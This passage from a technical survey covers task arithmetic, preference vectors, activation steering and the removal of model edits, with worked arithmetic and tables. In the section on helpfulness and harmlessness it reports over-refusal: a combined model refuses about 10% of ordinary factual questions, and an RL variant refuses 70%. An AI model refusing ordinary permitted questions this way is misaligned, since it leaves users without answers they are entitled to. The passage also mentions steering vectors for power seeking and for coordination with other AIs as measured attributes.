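If this holds, adding the digits vector never changes how the model classifies a car. One can measure violations by counting how often the combined model and the single-task model disagree on that task's inputs. In the smaller CLIP model, disagreements were rare when the vectors were added at low strengths but increased once both strengths exceeded 1. The property comes from pre-training, since networks with random weights didn't have it.

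The condition specifies which inputs a task vector affects, but not whether it helps or harms performance on them. Subtracting a vector from a disentangled model doesn't affect the other tasks, but it doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect to adding the vector on its own task. The definition also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. This is reasonable for photographs of cars and scans of digits, but a casual tone and brevity can apply to the same prompt. On such prompts, the condition can't hold for both vectors unless at least one of them has no effect.

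In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) treat each column of a weight matrix as one internal feature, and call a model specialised if different tasks rely on different columns. Using the first-order approximation, they prove that specialisation is enough for weight disentanglement.

The proof adds up the interference column by column. On an input from task 1, the interference from task 2 is

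sum over columns of (task 2's change to the column) · (gradient of the output with respect to the column)

If task 1 doesn't use a column, the gradient for that column is zero. If task 2 doesn't use it, fine-tuning on task 2 leaves it unchanged. So if the two tasks have no columns in common, every term is zero.

Tasks that share a column can interfere, but they don't always. Suppose task 2 changes a shared column by (2, 1). If the gradient for an input from task 1 is (1, −2), the inner product is zero and the output doesn't change. If the gradient is (1, 1), the output changes by about 3. Liu and colleagues say that full specialisation is rare in practice because tasks often rely on the same features. Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change closer to right angles with each other. They report that it improves several methods of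 combining task vectors.

They also found that most columns in a pre-trained CLIP model are nearly perpendicular, which they read as a sign of specialisation. This is weak evidence, because random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

### Combining preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness

Preferences are a harder case because they often concern the same prompts. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, fine-tuned four copies of a language model with DPO. One learned to favour helpful answers and one learned to favour harmless answers. The other two used the same answer pairs with the labels swapped, so they learned to favour unhelpful and harmful answers. Subtracting the weights gives two preference vectors:

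p(helpful) = θ(helpful) − θ(unhelpful)

p(harmless) = θ(harmless) − θ(harmful)

Users can add both to the starting model and choose a strength for each without further training.

Training on swapped labels didn't produce the exact reverse of the original change. In the three models tested, the task vectors for helpful and unhelpful answers had cosines of −0.65, −0.71 and −0.50, where exact opposites would have −1. If the two vectors have equal lengths, they can be written as s + c and −s + c, where c is a change that both training runs share. At a cosine of −0.71, c accounts for 14% of the squared length, and at −0.50 for 25%. It might include whatever the model learns from the style of the answers, whichever one the label favours. Subtracting one vector from the other removes c and leaves 2s.

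In Llama-3.1-8B, the full preference vectors scored higher than the helpful and harmless task vectors alone. Models trained on human preferences scored helpfulness at 2.00 instead of 1.45, and harmlessness at 3.25 instead of 1.27. But by the same calculation, the full helpfulness vector is about 1.85 times as long as the single task vector, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger edit.

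The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.40, so they partly reinforce each other. Liang and colleagues varied the strengths of both vectors from −1 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the scores changed smoothly, with little conflict. Negative strengths reversed the effects, as expected. A finer test between 0.5 and 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, because strengthening either preference didn't consistently improve the other. Performance was best at strengths of around 1.

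A high harmlessness score can also come from refusing too often. The combined model refused about 10% of ordinary factual questions. Replacing DPO with a reinforcement learning method raised harmlessness from 3.25 to 5.93, but the model then refused 70% of those questions.

They then added vectors for supportive counselling and for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. The table shows the scores in Llama-3.2-3B. Each column has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a column.

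| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless, counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpful, harmless, honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score was higher than in the starting model but lower than the best in its column. Adding the counselling vector to the helpful and harmless ones made the model less honest than it was before any edits.

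If the effects added up, the rows with three vectors would predict the last row. Starting from the model with two vectors, adding the counselling vector lowers harmlessness by 0.68 and adding the honesty vector lowers it by 0.22, which predicts a score of 2.69 with both, close to the actual 2.67. The predictions for the counselling and honesty scores are also fairly close (5.81 and −0.34), but the prediction for helpfulness is 1.92 and the actual score is 1.01. The honesty vector raises helpfulness by 0.88 when added without the counselling vector, but slightly lowers it when the counselling vector is already there.

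## Can one edit be removed without disturbing the others?

Subtracting the counselling vector from a model with all four preference vectors leaves exactly the weights that the other three would have produced, because each vector came from separate training runs and none depends on another. The remaining behaviours may still shift. Removal is harder when someone computes an edit on a model that already contains earlier ones, because the new edit then depends on the earlier ones being there.

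### When order matters

Vectors added at the same layer commute, so adding them in either order gives h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂. Subtracting a₁v₁ then leaves h + a₂v₂, even if the two vectors overlap.

Projections usually don't commute. Take the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and the activation (3, 1). Projecting out d₁ gives (0, 1), and then projecting out d₂ gives (−0.48, 0.36). The score along d₁ was zero after the first projection, but the second has changed it to −0.48. In the opposite order, the result is (0, −1.08), which has no component along d₁ but a score of −0.86 along d₂. In general, the two results differ by

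c[(h·d₂)d₁ − (h·d₁)d₂]

where c is the cosine between the directions. This is zero for every activation only if the directions are at right angles or parallel.

Setting a score to a chosen value causes the same problem. Suppose one edit sets the score of (3, 1) along d₁ to 4, which gives (4, 1), and a second sets the score along d₂ to 0, which gives (2.08, −1.56). The second edit lowers the score along d₁ from 4 to 2.08. Removing the first edit by subtracting the (1, 0) it added then changes the score along d₂ from 0 to −0.6, because the second edit subtracted 3.2 along d₂, of which 0.6 was there only because of the first edit.

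*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* measured how the order of edits affects interference between them in Llama 2. The vectors for power seeking and coordination with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Power seeking's sensitivity to the coordination setting was 1.49 when power seeking was set first, 0.14 when it was set second, and 2.17 with ordinary addition. Setting an attribute second didn't always reduce its sensitivity. Accepting correction, paired with wealth seeking at a cosine similarity of 0.30, had a sensitivity of 0.53 when set first and 0.75 when set second. Later layers also respond to the rest of the activation, so an exact score at one layer doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

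In the paper's alternative coordinates, the sensitivity of power seeking was 1.11 regardless of the order of the edits. Anyone who saved the old value of one coordinate can also undo an edit to it by restoring that value, without changing the other coordinate.

### Removing one edit from a sequence

*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) distinguishes sequential editing, which changes one fact after another, from batch editing, which changes many in a single update. In sequential editing, the editor computes each change from the current weights. If edit i comes before edit j, it has already moved fact j's value by p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ when the editor reaches fact j, where δᵢ is the change made to fact i's value and p is the overlap coefficient from earlier. Edit j then adds only the remaining change needed to reach fact j's target value.

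If someone now subtracts the saved change for edit i, the part it supplied disappears and nothing replaces it. From the formulas of Hu and colleagues, it follows that

new value of fact j = current value − p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ

The same formula applies to a fact edited before i, but there the subtraction repairs damage. The editor had already put that fact on target when edit i pushed it away. Facts that nobody edited benefit in the same way. (If the shifts from other edits happened to offset the one from edit i, removing it can increase the total error.)

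For example, suppose facts A, B and C each have a single number as their value, starting at 0, and p is 0.02 between every pair. An editor sets A, B and C to 10, in that order, and later subtracts the saved change for B.

| Fact | After all three edits | After subtracting edit B | If B had never been edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.39 | 10.19 | 10.20 |
| B | 10.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| C | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.00 |

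A moves closer to its target and C moves away from it. A shift of 2% is unlikely to change an answer, but the shifts add up if someone removes many edits. Removing 400 edits of equal size moves a later fact by 0.4 times the size of one edit if the shifts have random signs, and by 8 times that size if they all have the same sign.

At p = 1, removing a single edit is enough to spoil a later one. Suppose one edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome and a second moves it from Rome to Lyon. The second edit adds v(Lyon) − v(Rome), where v(X) is the value that produces the answer X. Subtracting the first edit, v(Rome) − v(Paris), leaves v(Lyon) − v(Rome) + v(Paris), which may not produce the name of any city. Subtracting the edits in reverse order avoids this, because no later edit depends on the most recent one.

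Two facts about one subject can also have a p close to 1, because the editor attaches both to the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it didn't. The experiment added edits instead of removing them, but in both cases the size of the shift depends on how much the keys overlap.

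Some editing methods take earlier edits into account when computing a new one. *BetaEdit* (2026) proves that this keeps the total weight change smaller, assuming that the edits don't conflict. This approach only partly solves the removal problem. A method can shape edit i to avoid the keys of earlier facts, but not those of facts that haven't been added yet, so removing edit i would leave earlier facts alone and still disturb later ones. The reliable remedy is to restore the weights from before edit i and redo every later edit.

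*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) proves that patches to separate parts of a network can be applied in either order with the same result and removed independently. If two patches write to the same place, removing the earlier one restores the initial values there and erases the later patch. Subtracting a change is therefore better than copying back old weights without redoing the later edits.

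Later edits can also weaken an earlier deletion. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers cut a fact about the Eiffel Tower out of a small Qwen2 model and then cut two unrelated concepts. The fact's negative log-likelihood rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first cut, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the next two. Its probability therefore dropped from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.5% and 0.8%. By the end, the fact was nearly 60 times as likely as it was just after its deletion, but still far less likely than it was originally. A second small model also showed a partial return. This is a reason to test for private information deleted this way after each later edit.

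### Edits solved as a batch

The weight change from a batch update can be split into one term per fact, but each term depends on the whole batch.

Suppose two facts have the whitened keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Editing the first fact alone gives the change δ₁(1, 0)ᵀ. If one update must hit both targets exactly, the first fact's term becomes δ₁(1, −0.75)ᵀ, which adds δ₁ to the output for k₁ and nothing to the output for k₂. The second fact's term is δ₂(0, 1.25)ᵀ. Adding a third fact to the batch would generally change both terms.

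Subtracting δ₁(1, −0.75)ᵀ from the batch's weight change restores the first fact and leaves the second on target, whereas subtracting δ₁(1, 0)ᵀ would restore the first but shift the second by −0.6δ₁. Computing the correct term requires δ₁ and all the keys in the batch, which cannot be recovered from the weight change alone. The term that remains is 25% longer than an edit of the second fact alone, δ₂(0.6, 0.8)ᵀ, so it will typically disturb facts outside the batch more. With MEMIT, which allows small errors, the terms separate less cleanly. The simplest way to remove one fact is to restore the weights from before the batch and solve it again without that fact.

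### Removing chosen edits without a record

Youssef and colleagues delete the largest singular components, which removes most edits at once. In a Llama 3 model with 100 ROME edits, this deletion left the next token unchanged for only 31% of the edited facts that were meant to stay.

Jiang and colleagues try to remove only the chosen edits, assuming that someone has already detected which facts to reverse. They start from the same decomposition of the edited matrix into terms σabᵀ. They then multiply every entry of each vector a and b by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, instead of deleting the 512 largest terms (256 in GPT2-XL), and rescale each vector to its original length. If an edit occupies only some of the entries, closing those gates can remove it and leave other edits in the same term.

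The gates are trained on reworded questions about the chosen facts. One part of the objective pulls the model's output towards that of a reference model with all 512 terms deleted. Another penalises changes to the layer's output at every token except the subject's last, where these editing methods act. No part of the objective directly protects the other edits, because the person reversing the chosen ones doesn't know what the others are.

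The penalty and the rescaling both helped preserve the retained edits. In GPT2-XL with ROME edits, the share of retained edits that gave the same next token fell from 74% to 23% without the penalty and to 61% without the rescaling. All gates start at 0.9, which would shrink every term to 81% of its size. Rescaling cancels any such uniform shrinkage.

The table shows results for reversing 50 edits at once in Llama 3 on CounterFact. The targeted columns give the share of facts chosen for reversal whose next token matched the original model's, and the last column gives the share of other edited facts whose next token stayed the same. SimIE corrects each new ROME edit for the earlier ones.

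| Editing method | Edits in the model | Targeted, before reversal | Targeted, after reversal | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| SimIE | 100 | 30% | 74% | 80% |
| SimIE | 1,000 | 14% | 81% | 63% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 28% |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 26% | 50% | 57% |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 21% | 55% | 44% |

Selective reversal worked fairly well for ROME and SimIE, which edit one layer, and much less well for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which spread each edit over several. With SimIE and AlphaEdit, increasing the number of edits mainly harmed the retained facts, while the targeted facts did slightly better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more edits make the relevant entries more likely to overlap. The model with 1,000 MEMIT edits was probably broken before the reversal began, since its output on the targeted questions had a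 divergence of 17.0 from the original model, compared with 3.8 after 100 edits.

The figures for targeted edits come from reworded questions like those used in training. On the exact prompts the editor used, the match for ROME edits fell from 76% to 46% in Llama 3 and from 96% to 59% in GPT2-XL. More of the retained facts were unchanged on their original prompts, including 100% in Llama 3. So the method disturbs other edits less than the table shows, but it also removes fewer of the targeted ones.

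Editing the chosen facts back, or re-editing, is a strong alternative to the gates. When Jiang and colleagues reversed one SimIE edit at a time in Llama 3, re-editing left 99% of the other edits unchanged, compared with 93% for the gates, and did slightly better on the targeted fact. The gates had a clearer advantage with 50 reversals at once on the ZsRE questions. In GPT2-XL with ROME edits, they preserved 77% of the other edits, compared with 47% for re-editing. Both methods use the same reference model's output as their target, so neither can be expected to do much better than that model. For ROME edits in Llama 3 on CounterFact, the reference model matched the original on 79% of targeted facts.

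### Keeping edits apart

All these difficulties come from storing many edits in the same weights. *HoReN* (2026) contrasts editing methods that do this with methods that freeze the model and store edits in a separate module, which the model uses when it answers.

SoLA, the method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, gives each edit its own LoRA module, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. It stores each module with a key taken from the activation at the last token of the edit's question. For a new question, SoLA finds the nearest key and switches on that key's module if the distance is below 0.01; otherwise, the original model answers without any module.

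Each module trains on the frozen model without the others, so no edit relies on another. Deleting a key therefore restores the old answer exactly, unless a second key is also within 0.01 of the question, in which case the model uses that key's module instead.

The published rollback test lists only five edited questions. The researchers deleted the keys for four of them, and the model returned to its original answers on all four. For instance, it again placed the star Nu Cancri in Hydra instead of Cancer. The fifth question, about an actor in the film *Blow Dry*, kept its edited answer. The claim that rollback leaves other edits alone therefore rests on one question and the logic of the design. The paper also calls this the first controllable rollback of edits, although OneEdit had described subtracting cached edits in 2024.

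Storing edits separately requires extra memory. In GPT2-XL, SoLA adds rank-4 modules to two matrices, using 64,000 numbers per module, compared with 8,000 for a saved ROME edit. With a separate module for each of 10,000 facts, the modules would hold 640 million numbers, more than 40% of the size of the model. The paper's much smaller figure of 0.08 million comes from a test on BERT, an older and smaller model. It counts only trainable parameters, and SoLA trains only the newest module at any time.

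Routing can also fail if a reworded question lands more than 0.01 from its key, in which case the model gives the old answer as if the edit had been removed. Hu and colleagues note that editors of this kind usually generalise poorly. The SoLA paper plots five questions and shows that each clusters with its rewordings, but it doesn't report how many rewordings fall within the 0.01 threshold. SoLA scored 0.73 out of 1 on edited ZsRE questions, but that score doesn't separate routing failures from edits that the module never learned properly.

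Frozen keys avoid a failure seen in MELO, an earlier system that groups similar edits and moves the centre of each group as new edits arrive. In the SoLA paper's tests, as these updates accumulated, MELO sent more questions to the wrong module, and its accuracy fell on both edited and unedited data.

Keeping edits separate is also a limitation when facts are related. SoLA switches on only the module with the nearest key, so it can apply at most one edit to a question that depends on two edited facts. *K-Edit* (2025) describes an editor that follows each edit with further edits to related facts. Computing the follow-up edits after the first ones worked better than computing them all at once, scoring 14.5 against 12.6 in one comparison and 17.0 against 12.7 in another. If an editor moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and then changes its country to Italy, removing only the first edit puts the tower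 back in Paris but leaves its country as Italy. The second edit should be removed too, so a system that keeps every edit separate needs a record of which ones belong together.
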